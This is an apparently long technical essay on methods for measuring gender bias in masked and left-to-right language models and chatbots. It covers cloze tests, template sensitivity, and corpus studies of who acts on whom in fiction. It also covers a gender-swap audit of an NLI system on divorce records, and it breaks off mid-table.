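In *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022) reworded the first 100 items of CrowS-Pairs, a collection of paired sentences about advantaged and disadvantaged groups. They kept the words for the group and replaced the stereotyped phrase, so "bad at saving money" became "bad at cutting expenditure" in one version. This produced 383 pairs. They checked whether each of five masked models scored the stereotyped sentence higher in every version of an item, or in none.

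All four versions of an item agreed for 75 percent of the items in DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT, and for 57 percent in MPNet, a related model. The other three models fell in between. On the gender items, agreement was 67 percent for the smaller BERT, 43 percent for the larger RoBERTa and 38 percent for the largest ALBERT. These figures are well above the 12.5 percent expected if each version came out at random. Still, with agreement at 43 percent, a single sentence is a poor guide to what RoBERTa has learned about gender.

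The main reason is that most of the differences were tiny, between −0.25 and 0.25 on a logarithmic scale. For an item comparing a white and a black man who attack a girl, BERT's difference was −0.024 with "attacked", 0.015 with "assaulted" and −0.067 with "ambushed". (The paper prints almost the same three numbers for RoBERTa, so one of the rows may be a copying error.) A change of this size wouldn't reverse BERT's agent gap for "guide", which is 0.68 on a logarithmic scale. The gap for "inspire", about 0.22, could reverse more easily, and so could theme scores near zero.

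Larger swings appear in Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They started with the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", in which the target is a gendered word and the attribute is a character trait. Using the smaller RoBERTa and the base-rate correction of Kurita and colleagues, they counted the traits that the model associated more strongly with the male word:

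| Template | Positive traits, % male | Negative traits, % male |
|---|---|---|
| [TARGET] is ... | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| [TARGET] was ... | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| [TARGET] can be described as ... | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Average of four rewordings | 52.5 | 55.3 |

RoBERTa associated nearly four in five traits with women when the wording used "is", but about two in three with men when it used "was". Both good and bad traits followed this pattern, so the wording seems to have shifted a general preference for male or female words, which the correction for base rates didn't remove.

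Seshadri and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model trained for NLI on "A [subject] [verb] a [object]", almost the same sentence frame that Dutta and colleagues used. The premise names someone by occupation, and the hypothesis replaces the occupation with a gendered word, as in "A doctor bought a car" and "A woman bought a car". The right answer is always "neutral", because the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. In the original wording, the model gave this answer 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. In the passive ("A car was bought by a woman"), the model answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words.

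They also replaced "a" with "the" and the past tense with the present, but didn't publish separate figures for these changes. The published average over the rewordings (2.8 points) and standard deviation (17.1 points) are only possible if one of these two changes gave a positive result and the other a negative one. So the choice of article or tense can apparently affect which gender the NLI system treats better.

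Results were less sensitive to wording in sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, where 27 of 40 rewordings led to the same conclusion as the original. Nine removed a significant gender difference, three created one, and one reversed the direction of the difference. The researchers wrote the rewordings by hand and had other specialists check them, so they weren't searching for the phrases that would change the results most.

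The tense is the most obvious thing to check for the agent and theme scores, because Dutta and colleagues don't state which one they used. The article also matters, because "a" excludes every answer that begins with a vowel sound, such as "officer", "actress" or "usher". With "the", these words become possible answers, which could lower the probabilities of both "man" and "woman". "The" also suggests that the text has already mentioned the person, as in a story.

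"Husband" and "wife" matter most for the group's purpose because it used those words for the litigants in its divorce records. "A [MASK] tortures a wife" is odd English, so the template would have to become "The [MASK] tortured the wife". But "husband" is such an obvious answer there that its probability might be close to 1, and so might the probability of "wife" in the swapped sentence. Subtracting one probability from the other would then give a small gap even if the odds differed a lot.

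Using "husband" and "wife" would also help with the base-rate problem. Kaneko and Bollegala counted words in Wikipedia and the book collection used to train BERT, and found "wife" more often than "husband". A frequency effect should therefore favour "wife". If "husband" still scored much higher as the agent, word frequency would be a poor explanation.

Two articles, two tenses and two pairs of nouns combine to make eight templates, or 39,104 sentences for the 1,222 power verbs. An investigator could analyse these sentences with the method of Shrestha and colleagues, which treats the templates and the tested words as samples from larger sets. The estimated uncertainty then reflects how the result might differ with other templates or words.

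Their own results show why this is worthwhile. They tested whether the larger BERT associates character traits with men or women, using templates with and without the word "personality". For empathy words, the lean towards men was 2.49 in templates without "personality" (of the form "my mother is cautious") and 0.07 in templates with it. In the larger RoBERTa, significant gender differences on traits related to conscientiousness appeared mainly in the sentences the model could predict most easily. If power verbs behave the same way, the many strange sentences on that list may be diluting a larger gap in the natural ones.

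### Scoring sentences without a blank

Kaneko and Bollegala object that the cloze test hides the word whose probability it measures. Several words may fit the blank, so any one of them can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to bias. Hiding words also favours those that are common in the training text. Most applications give the model complete sentences, so its behaviour with blanks may not carry over to those applications.

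They support the first objection with StereoSet, a set of stereotype tests that offer two possible answers for each blank. BERT's top guess was one of the two only 2.2 percent of the time. This matters little for "A [MASK] guides a woman", where BERT gives "man" a probability of 0.71, but more for "inspire", where 80 percent of the probability goes to other words.

Their alternative, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), shows the model the whole sentence and asks it to predict every word anyway:

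AUL(S) = (1/|S|) Σ log P(w_i | S)

S is the sentence, |S| is its number of tokens, and w_i is the token in position i. A model could score perfectly by copying its input, but BERT doesn't, because its internal representation of each word mixes in information from the other words and loses some of the original. BERT's training includes some prediction of visible tokens, since it leaves a tenth of the tokens selected for prediction unchanged. A variant called AULA gives more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention.

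On CrowS-Pairs, they calculated the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scored higher. A model with no overall preference would score 50.

| Model | Masked score | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.6 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa | 65.5 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| ALBERT | 60.4 | 53.3 | 53.1 |

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that masked scores exaggerate bias. The lower numbers alone don't prove this, because nobody knows the true value, but a comparison with human judgment gives better evidence. Kaneko and Bollegala tested how well each score identified the pairs that most annotators considered biased, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For BERT, AULA reached 0.71 and AUL 0.68, both better than the masked score's 0.57, though none of the three is very accurate.

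Copying remains a concern. When the words of each sentence were shuffled, the share that BERT recovered fell from 82.8 to 69.6 percent. The paper presents this drop as evidence that the score depends on meaning, but BERT must still have recovered many of the shuffled words by copying them.

For the gender test, an investigator would take the difference between the AUL scores for "A man guides a woman" and "A woman guides a man". The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the other three words are equally easy to recover in both sentences.

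| Position | A man guides a woman | A woman guides a man | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | "man": 0.90 | "woman": 0.80 | 0.118 |
| Theme | "woman": 0.85 | "man": 0.90 | −0.057 |

The differences add up to 0.061, and dividing by five words gives 0.012 in favour of the male guide. "Man" is easier to recover than "woman" in both positions, but most of that advantage cancels because each sentence contains both words. A general base rate therefore affects AUL less than it affects the agent score, but one that applies only to grammatical subjects would still affect AUL. The total also combines the two roles, so anyone interested in agents and themes would have to report the rows separately.

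A more familiar method hides each word in turn and adds up the logarithms. Researchers call the result the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL, and it already contains the comparisons in the original test:

PLL(A man v a woman) − PLL(A woman v a man) = agent gap − theme gap + verb gap + article gaps

Each gap here is a difference in logarithms. The agent gap compares the probability of "man" in "A [MASK] v a woman" with that of "woman" in "A [MASK] v a man", where v is a verb. For "guide" in BERT, this gap is 0.68. The theme gap uses the comparison that Dutta and colleagues describe in their prose. The verb gap compares the probability of the verb in "A man [MASK] a woman" and "A woman [MASK] a man", and the article gaps compare the probability of each "a" in the same way.

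The formula subtracts the theme gap, so a preference for "man" that is equally strong in both blanks cancels out, even when words like "cart" take most of the theme blank's probability. If the PLL difference for power verbs were near zero while the agent score stayed at 0.32, a general preference for "man" would become a more likely explanation of the published scores.

### Other fill-in-the-blank tests

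Several studies have looked for gender preferences using other blanks, some involving verbs. In *UnMASKed*, Parra (2024) hid the subject pronoun in 700 sentences about work in seven fields, such as "[MASK] held the meeting", and compared the total probability of male pronouns with that of female ones. Parra summarised each field by the probability that a randomly chosen male score is higher than a randomly chosen female one.

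For BERT this number was between 0.80 and 1.00 in six of the fields, including art and design (0.80) and service management (0.91), which Parra had classified as stereotypically female. Only fashion leaned towards women, at 0.16. RoBERTa had the same pattern. A preference for "he" in nearly every field looks like a base rate for subjects, one possible source of the agent gap. But these sentences mention only one person, so they can't show whether "him" would be equally favoured as the theme.

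Not all masked models show this preference. A version of DistilBERT trained on 104 languages scored 0.50 for sports, 0.43 for finance and 0.17 for art and design. Parra compared three English models with their multilingual versions across the seven fields, and the multilingual version was closer to neutral in 14 of the 21 comparisons.

Parra also kept "he" or "she" visible and hid the verb, so the pronouns' base rates could not directly affect the result. In BERT, "led" was about twice as probable after "he" as after "she", and "edited" was nearly twice as probable. RoBERTa favoured "leads" for men and "attends" and "remembers" for women. Leading fits the idea that models associate power with men, but editing is a weaker example. These results are suggestive at best, because the test used ten sentences for each gender and considered only the model's top five answers. It also covered only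 who acts, not who is acted on.

Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, put the agent at the end of a passive clause, as in "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]." A passive control for the gender test would use the same position. Their main model, the left-to-right GPT-2 XL, favoured "him" in 51 percent of the sentences, and in 40 percent when "someone" replaced the occupation.

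A preference for female agents at the end of a sentence would count against the idea that models favour men as agents wherever the agent appears. But "him" and "her" aren't directly comparable, because "her" is also a possessive. "Crafted by her" can continue with "mother" or "team", while "crafted by him" can't. A model that isn't given the end of the sentence should therefore give "her" some extra probability. Using "a man" and "a woman" would avoid this problem.

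Sabir and Sharma then adjust the model's probabilities to emphasise the verb. Their ClozeGender score is

score = P(pronoun | preceding words)^(1 − sim)

where sim is the similarity between the pronoun and the verb in a separate set of word embeddings. A higher similarity makes the exponent smaller and the score larger. They conclude that verbs lean male. On their own sentences the evidence is thin, since the male share was between 46 and 55 percent depending on the embeddings. On two older collections it was between 81 and 98 percent. The embeddings can't distinguish the person who slaps from the person who is slapped, however, so the adjustment is no help in separating agents from themes. The things acted on in their own sentences are also objects, such as recipes, which means there is no one for the agent to change places with.

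Hossain and colleagues hid pronouns in sentences about occupations and scored the strength of the gender preference in seven masked models. The scores don't follow a simple pattern. On "he" and "she", the larger BERT scored higher than the smaller one (1.98 against 1.27), but the larger RoBERTa scored lower than the smaller one (0.79 against 1.64). The larger ALBERT scored only 0.25 on "he" and "she" but 2.26 on "his" and "her", equivalent to typical preferences of about 1.2 to 1 and 4.8 to 1. These results concern occupations and pronouns, with no theme.

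In their trait study, Shrestha and colleagues hid the gendered word, as the agent test does. The larger BERT leaned towards men on every group of positive traits, while the larger RoBERTa leaned towards women on every group. But Dutta and colleagues found almost identical agent scores for BERT and RoBERTa. This similarity therefore doesn't simply reflect a gender preference that both models show in any sentence. The agent score may depend on something more specific to subjects or verbs.

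Shrestha and colleagues added negative traits and reversed the sign of their scores, so that associating women with "cruel" would count against women. RoBERTa's lean towards women then nearly vanished for most groups of traits. For serenity, it fell from 1.00 to 0.08. RoBERTa may favour the female word in these sentences whether the trait is good or bad, so its lean doesn't seem to come from associating women with good character.

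### Models that read from left to right

The four test sentences would work unchanged in newer encoders that learn by filling blanks, such as ModernBERT. They would also work in masked diffusion language models, which write text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. None of the studies above includes either kind of model. The test needs a different calculation for a model that predicts the next word.

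A model that predicts each word from the words before it can score a complete sentence by multiplying those probabilities. Comparing "A man guides a woman" with "A woman guides a man" then means comparing the probabilities at each word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Man as agent | Woman as agent | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, after "A" | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
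| "guides", after the agent | 0.00010 | 0.00015 | −0.41 |
| "a", after "guides" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Theme, after "guides a" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Whole sentence | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.51 |

In this example, the sentence with the male guide is 1.7 times as probable, even though "guides" itself is more probable after "woman". The first row is the base rate, which is the same for every verb because the model hasn't seen the verb yet, so an investigator can leave it out. Investigators can't separate the base rate as cleanly in masked models.

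The theme score needs no adjustment, since "A woman guides a" already ends where the blank would be. For the agent score, the closest equivalent to the cloze test is to calculate the probability of the whole sentence with "man", "woman" and other nouns in the first position, and divide each probability by their total. Using "A woman is guided by a" is simpler because the next word is the agent, but it makes the sentence passive.

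The choice of scoring rule can matter as much here as in masked models. Sabir and Sharma scored the same sentences with GPT-2 XL using two rules. Scoring only the final pronoun gave a male share of 51 percent, while averaging over the whole sentence gave 82 percent. The words before the pronoun are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what follows it, perhaps the full stop, or from a detail of the calculation.

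Shrestha and colleagues also extended their trait test to Llama 3.1, a left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, and found no significant difference between men and women. This result comes from only one model and a test without themes, but it is a reason not to assume that gaps in BERT carry over to later systems.

### Role-swapped questions for chatbots

Chatbots have had further training to give acceptable answers, and their makers often don't reveal word probabilities. Researchers therefore swap the genders in a question and compare the replies. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave GPT-4 a story in which a bomb-disposal expert can stop a nuclear explosion only by using violence on an innocent person. The expert was Andrew or Amanda, and the victim was Adam or Anna. GPT-4 rated how much it agreed that the violence was okay, from 1 (strongly disagree)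 to 7 (strongly agree), 20 times for each combination of names.

| | Male victim | Female victim |
|---|---|---|
| Male expert | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Female expert | 6.40 | 3.10 |

The paper reports the averages for the two mixed-gender pairs, and those for the same-gender pairs can be calculated from its regression coefficients. Swapping the genders in a mixed pair changes the rating by 4.65 points. The same-gender pairs show that, on average, a female expert raises the rating by 1.95 points and a male victim raises it by 2.70. GPT-4's answers therefore depended on the gender of both people, and somewhat more on the victim's. The original gender test can't separate these two effects because it discards the same-gender answers.

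This doesn't contradict the high probability RoBERTa gives to men as the people who abuse or slap women, because the chatbot test measures approval and the cloze test measures how well a word fits. A model can treat male violence against women as both common and especially wrong, as much writing does.

The result also depends on how the question is asked. When Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank harassment, abuse, torture and killing by how wrong they are, it made no distinction by gender. Twenty answers to one story show only how consistently GPT-4 responds to that story, not whether another story would have the same effect.

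*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, a follow-up with ten newer models, changed only the victim's gender. It asked each model whether it is okay to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, repeating each version 50 times. Six models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. GPT-5.5's acceptability ratings for abuse averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman, while Claude Fable 5's averaged 5.06 and 4.79. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated torture 7 for either victim, but rated abuse 7 for a man and 1.48 for a woman. The question doesn't mention who would commit the violence, so these results concern only the gender of the person acted on.

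Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to using swapped pairs in *Harsher on Male?*. They wrote 1,298 descriptions of bad behaviour in which the person responsible asks for advice. In the stories about couples, one version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend. Everything else is the same. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rated the tone of each reply.

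All ten chatbots placed the full blame on the man more often than on the woman, by 23 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 22.3. Because there were so many different stories, an accident of wording is a much less likely explanation here than it is for a single question about a nuclear bomb.

Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the ten models tested, and a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" would reveal the user's likely gender to it, so some of the gap could come from the rating. Si and colleagues also included conflicts outside relationships, where only the wrongdoer's gender changed. The gap in full blame for these was about 6 points. The smaller gap might mean that the partner's gender matters, or only that models give different advice about quarrels at work. Stories about same-gender couples could help distinguish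 these explanations.

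## Gender roles in the training text, and whether equality is the right standard

BERT learned its probabilities from books and Wikipedia, so the agent gap may reflect how often men and women act on each other in what people write. If so, a model could fail the test by predicting text well, which makes it less clear that equal probabilities are the right standard.

### Who acts on whom in fiction

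*The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* (Stuhler, 2024) provides the closest match to the swapped pairs, a count of who acts on whom in 87,531 works of fiction. Stuhler used software to find clauses with one character as the subject and another as the object, reversing the roles in passive clauses, and kept only pairs of characters with at least five actions between them. In the average book, men acting on women made up 26.6 percent of these actions and women acting on men 23.1 percent. Men acting on men made up 38.9 percent and women acting on women 11.4 percent.

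These four shares are enough to estimate the gender test's result for fiction. Suppose a program can fill each blank only with "man" or "woman", and does so in proportion to the shares. When a woman is the theme, the agent is a man in 26.6 / (26.6 + 11.4) of cases, or 0.70. When a man is the theme, the agent is a woman in 23.1 / (23.1 + 38.9) of cases, or 0.37. The table gives the resulting gaps, along with those for two imaginary versions of the same fiction.

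| Fiction | P(man), woman as theme | P(woman), man as theme | Agent gap | Theme gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Men and women act on each other equally often | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Men act on men as often as women act on women | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The agent gap of 0.33 in fiction is almost the same as BERT's average of 0.32 on the power verbs, and the two figures behind it, 0.70 and 0.37, are close to BERT's probabilities for "guide" (0.71 and 0.36). Much of this similarity is probably luck, because BERT divides its probability among thousands of words, while Stuhler counted every verb that connects two characters, including "love" and "believe". The theme gap in fiction is also far above BERT's 0.01, although words for things may be lowering BERT's theme score.

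The second row shows that the agent gap would still be 0.30 if men and women acted on each other equally often, because fiction has many more scenes between men than between women. The seven-to-six imbalance alone produces a gap of only 0.04. A model that had learned only how often each gender appears in such scenes could therefore have a large agent score.

The imbalance between men and women nearly halved between 1850 and 2010, though it grew again for much of the twentieth century. Male and female authors both make men more active than women, but the gap is larger in books by men, who wrote about two thirds of the collection. Among authors whom Stuhler used reading lists to identify as feminist, men's share of the actions exceeded women's by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 overall. Men are more central to most plots, but this accounts for less than a fifth of the gap.

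### Film scripts and power verbs

Stuhler's main count doesn't separate power verbs from others. Sap and colleagues separated them by applying their lexicon to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters, of whom 34.6 percent were women. They tested whether a character's verbs predict the character's gender, after adjusting for how much text the character has. With each standard-deviation increase in how often a character was the agent of power verbs, the odds that the character was a woman fell by about 37 percent. Verbs that give the agent less authority than the theme did not significantly predict gender.

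This is the best evidence that power verbs in particular tend to have male agents in text. It supports the idea that power contributes to the agent gap, which the cloze test couldn't show without a contrast set. But the analysis doesn't record the gender of the person acted on, so it counts a man who dominates other men the same as one who dominates women.

A larger film study suggests that the difference between roles is small when all verbs are included. Martinez, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2022), in *Boys don’t cry (or kiss or dance)*, used a version of BERT, trained further on labelled sentences, to find agents and patients in the scene descriptions of 912 scripts. Women were 32 percent of the agents whose gender was known and 34 percent of the patients. Men outnumber women by about two to one in both roles, so a writer's choice of whom to include matters much more here than the choice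 of who acts. (BERT's own gender associations may have affected some of the labels.)

### Novels and linguistics examples

To separate how often men appear from how often they act, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting the Male Gaze*, calculated the proportion of mentions of men in which the man is the agent, and did the same for women. Their score is

agency bias = (proportion for men / proportion for women) − 1

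A score of 0.1 means that when a man is mentioned, he is 10 percent more likely to be the agent. A set of 79 popular novels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries scored 0.067. Those by men scored 0.090, and those by women scored 0.014, which isn't significantly different from zero. Novels with a male first-person narrator scored highest, at 0.144.

Example sentences in linguistics are a tiny part of all writing, but they resemble the test sentences more than novels do, because linguists invent them and give them no context. Macaulay and Brice (1997), in *Don't touch my projectile*, found that nearly all the syntax textbook writers they studied favoured men as subjects and agents. One example was "The man is hitting the woman with a stick."

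Kotek, Dockum and colleagues, in *Gender bias and stereotypes in linguistic example sentences*, then examined three linguistics journals from 1997 to 2018. They found 2.1 men for every woman. Women were 30 percent of the agents, 35 percent of the patients and 43 percent of the recipients.

Luo and colleagues applied their score to both sets of examples, and the counts by Martinez and colleagues allow the same calculation for film.

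| Text | Agency bias |
|---|---|
| One syntax textbook, from Macaulay and Brice | 1.012 |
| Novels by men | 0.090 |
| Linguistics journals, from Kotek and colleagues | 0.067 |
| Film scripts, from Martinez and colleagues | 0.027 |
| Novels by women | 0.014 |

In the textbook, a mention of a man was twice as likely as a mention of a woman to be as an agent. The other scores point in the same direction but are small, much smaller than the gap in a model that gives "man" twice the probability of "woman". Most of a gap that size would have to come from men being mentioned more often, as it does in Stuhler's fiction.

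The gender balance also depends on the kind of verb. In the journals' examples about violence, men outnumbered women both as subjects (331 to 67) and in other positions (131 to 30). RoBERTa's scores on the unpleasant verbs have a similar pattern, with "man" ahead as both agent and theme. In the romantic and sexual examples, however, women were 44 percent of the subjects and 63 percent of the people in other positions, so a test restricted to verbs like "kiss" might produce a negative theme score.

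### The divorce records

A measure can miss such patterns entirely, as the divorce records that prompted the gender test show. Dutta and colleagues wanted to know whether the ten unpleasant verbs were closer to words for men or for women. They trained word embeddings on the records from scratch, so no associations could come from an earlier model.

In one version, they compared "husband" with "wife". In the other, they used a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find the subject and object of each unpleasant verb. They then replaced each mention of these people with one of four invented words, which stood for male perpetrator, female perpetrator, male victim and female victim.

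For each verb v, the association is the difference between two similarities:

d(v) = cos(v, m) − cos(v, f)

Here m and f are the embeddings of the male and female words, and cos is a standard measure of how similar two embeddings are. The final score is the average of d(v) over the verbs, divided by the standard deviation of d(v). A positive score means the verbs are, on average, closer to the male word.

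With "husband" and "wife", the score was close to zero over ten training runs, but this apparent equality came from two opposite patterns cancelling out. With the roles separated, the score was positive for perpetrators and negative for victims. The verbs were closer to men as the people who beat or threaten, and closer to women as the people beaten or threatened.

Word frequency could also have affected these scores, as it does in other embeddings. If the records contain many more male perpetrators than female ones, the two invented words were trained on different numbers of examples. The imbalance in the records would still be real, but the size of the score would be hard to interpret. The records also contain accusations, which the other spouse may deny in the next sentence.

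### How gender associations form during training

Further training on different text can change how BERT fills a blank. In *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation*, Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021) gave BERT extra training on film subtitles. (KhudaBukhsh also worked on the gender test.) They made separate versions for Bollywood and Hollywood, and for films from 1950–1969 and 2000–2020, then gave each the same fill-in-the-blank sentences about women and men.

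For women, the version trained on old Bollywood films ranked "prostitute", "servant" and "woman" highest, while the one trained on new films ranked "doctor", "woman" and "servant" highest. The average pleasantness of the answers rose by 22 percent for women and 5 percent for men. In Hollywood, it rose by 7 percent for women and 15 percent for men. The team compared these averages only within each gender, since people rate the word "woman" as much more pleasant than "man".

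Another sentence was "A beautiful woman should have [MASK] skin." The original BERT's top answer was "soft", and it was "fair" for every version further trained on film text. All the versions started from the same model, so the extra text is the obvious explanation for the change. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between a model and a corpus. But the test used only a few sentences, and none of them has both an agent and a theme.

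In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT on 508 books, without balancing the genders, and saved copies of the model throughout training. For each copy, they trained a simple classifier to separate male words from female ones using the model's internal representations. The classifiers' accuracy rose from 50 percent, which is chance, to 68 percent after two passes through the books and 92 percent after about twenty.

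They then used the classifier on job titles in short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). If the model's representation of "plumber" reflected the word "she", the classifier should have labelled it female. The label matched the subject's gender 82.5 percent of the time when the job was typical of that gender, but only 43.7 percent of the time when it wasn't.

The result was much worse for women in typically male jobs when the job title had no female ending. Only 9 percent of these representations fell on the female side, compared with 83 percent when the title had a female ending, as in "directrice" instead of "directeur". The model seems to treat the unmarked title as male even when the sentence is about a woman, probably because Dutch writers use these titles both for men and for people in general, much as English writers use "man".

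Klein and colleagues point out that their results show correlation, not causation, because grammar and stereotype are mixed in the training text. They also measured representations, which don't necessarily determine the word a model predicts.

None of this traces the agent score to particular text. An investigator could start by counting how often men act on women and women on men in Wikipedia for each of the 1,222 power verbs, then checking whether the verbs with the largest imbalance also have the largest gaps in BERT. A stronger test would be to train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on a copy that swaps "man" and "woman" only in sentences where one acts on the other. If the agent gap stayed about the same, those sentences would not be its main source, and the general frequency of men in the text would be a better explanation.

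### Three meanings of equality

Dutta and colleagues write that the paired probabilities should be equal "in an ideal world" where the model treats men and women equally. This claim could mean any of three things.

Equality could describe how people write or how they behave. It could be a norm that a model should assign equal probability to a man and a woman in a role, whatever its training text contains. Or it could be a requirement for a measuring instrument. For example, a system that counts who tortured whom in court records would have to treat a sentence about a wife exactly as it treats the same sentence about a husband.

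Equality doesn't accurately describe the fiction that Stuhler counted. It also requires more than men and women acting on each other equally often. They do so in the second row of the fiction table, yet the agent gap is 0.30. For both gaps to be zero, the fiction would also need as many actions between women as between men. So a positive agent score doesn't establish that a model misrepresents its training text, or even that men act on women more often than women act on men in that text.

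One response is to compare a model with real frequencies instead of with zero. Winogender, a test of how systems interpret pronouns, does this for occupations by checking a model's errors against American employment statistics. BERT's agent score of 0.32 looks like a large bias when compared with zero, but it seems not to be an exaggeration when compared with the 0.33 calculated from fiction. However, nobody publishes statistics on how often women guide or inspire men, and a comparison with text only shows whether the model adds to the imbalance that writers already created.

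### Should a model reproduce what people write?

The main objection to equality as a norm is that it conflicts with what the model learns to do. Training rewards a model for giving each word the probability that matches its frequency in that context. In the two-word version of Stuhler's fiction, "man" is the right answer 70 percent of the time when a woman is the theme. A model that gives "man" a probability of 0.70 has an average penalty of

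−(0.70 × ln 0.70 + 0.30 × ln 0.30) = 0.61

If the model gives both words a probability of 0.50, the simplest way to satisfy the equality, the penalty rises to 0.69. Training will therefore push the model away from equality unless someone changes the training text or the training goal.

This explains why a gap is likely, but it doesn't show that the gap is acceptable. The frequencies depend on whose books the developers chose, so developers have some control over them. In the books by feminist authors in Stuhler's collection, men and women act on each other almost equally often. A model trained only on those books would reflect its training text just as accurately.

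A harder objection is that men and women do some of these things at different rates in the world, not just in books. Men commit most rapes, so a model that gave "woman" the same probability as "man" in "A [MASK] rapes a man" and "A [MASK] rapes a woman" would be wrong about who commits rape. The imbalance in the divorce records also depends on the verb. After correcting their NLI system for gender bias, Dutta and colleagues found men described as the perpetrator more often for every unpleasant verb except "misbehave". The average difference was 0.41 for the five verbs that clearly involve physical harm, including "rape" and "beat", and 0.19 for the other five.

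It seems reasonable to use different standards for different verbs. For "rape", I would accept an unequal prediction, since it has a basis in known rates, and object only if it affected how a system interpreted a particular case. Equality makes more sense for "guide", "inspire" or "educate", where a lower probability for women has no comparable basis and could make a system less likely to suggest women for such roles.

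Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, found that bias tests often leave such decisions unstated. They examined four collections of paired sentences, including CrowS-Pairs and Winogender, and estimated that between 0 and 58 percent of the items, depending on the collection, were free of the problems they identified. Some of these problems are spelling mistakes, such as "Norweigan salmon" in an item meant to test for racial stereotypes, and others concern what a good model should do.

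Blodgett and colleagues object that CrowS-Pairs doesn't explain why an unbiased model should score 50 percent, or balance its items so that this score would indicate a lack of bias. They add that a true statement should arguably be more probable than its alternative. Symmetry between groups may even be undesirable if a test aims to reduce harm to one of them, as long as its designers state that aim and score the test accordingly.

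Two of their other points apply to the gender test, which appeared later. Equal probabilities don't guarantee good behaviour, since a model could equalise them by making women highly probable as torturers too. Removing base rates makes comparisons between sentences more meaningful, but it can hide a general preference for men that is harmful in itself.

### Equality as a requirement on an instrument

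The case for equality is strongest for Dutta and colleagues' purpose, which was to measure inequality in court records without adding to it. That case doesn't depend on whether men and women commit violence at different rates, because the records should show any difference without the system adding one.

Known rates help a reader interpret a single unclear sentence, but they make a count unreliable. If most batterers are men, "man" is the better guess when a record doesn't make clear who beat whom. But suppose 60 of 100 sentences are clear, with 30 male and 30 female perpetrators, and the system assigns the other 40 to men because men are more likely. It will report 70 men and 30 women. The extra 40 men come from the assumption, so citing the result as evidence for that assumption would be circular. It would be better to leave out the unclear sentences or report them separately.

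Even so, the cloze test doesn't check this requirement. It measures the probabilities a model assigns before it is given any record, while the requirement is that the instrument be fair about what the record says. Suppose a system starts with odds of 2 to 1 that the man is the torturer, and is then given "The wife tortured the husband", a sentence 1,000 times more likely if the woman is. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 500 to 1 in favour of the woman, so the initial odds hardly matter. If the sentence fits both possibilities equally well, the odds stay at 2 to 1 for the man.

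A system with unequal expectations can therefore still read clear sentences accurately, and those expectations distort its answers most where the wording is vague. Real NLI systems don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, so they could also misread clear sentences. To check the system itself, a researcher has to swap the genders in the records and see whether its answers swap too.

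## From gaps in word prediction to errors in applications

Dutta and colleagues ran this kind of swap on the NLI system they planned to use for the divorce records, a ready-made one from the AllenNLP software library. RoBERTa's agent score of 0.49 on the unpleasant verbs gave reason to fear that a system built on it would favour "A man tortures a woman" over "A woman tortures a man" regardless of what a sentence in the court records said, but only testing the system could confirm this.

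### Swapping husbands and wives in the court records

For "torture", the audit goes as follows:

1. Collect every sentence in the records that mentions a husband or wife and uses "torture" as a verb.
2. Have the system compare each sentence with both hypotheses. Take the share of sentences that support "A man tortures a woman" and subtract the share that support "A woman tortures a man". The result is the entailment gap.
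3. Flip every gendered word in the sentences and calculate the gap again, with the same two hypotheses.
4. Add the two gaps.

One of the group's examples is "Continuously her husband used to harass and torture her everyday", which supports "A man tortures a woman". The flipped version, "Continuously his wife used to harass and torture him everyday", should support "A woman tortures a man". A fair system therefore counts one match for each hypothesis, and the two cancel out. If the system recognises the violent husband but not the violent wife, male torturers outnumber female ones in the total.

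The bias score averages the size of this sum over the ten unpleasant verbs:

NLI bias = (1/|X|) Σ |gap(D_v) + gap(D_v, flipped)|

X is the set of verbs, and D_v is the set of court sentences that use the verb v. (Dutta and colleagues describe subtracting the second gap from the first, but that would double a fair system's gap instead of cancelling it, so they presumably used the formula.) A system would reach the maximum of 2 if it classified every sentence, original or flipped, as describing a man attacking a woman and never the reverse.

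The AllenNLP system scored 0.269. The made-up shares below show what a score of about that size could mean for one verb.

| Sentences | "A man tortures a woman" | "A woman tortures a man" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
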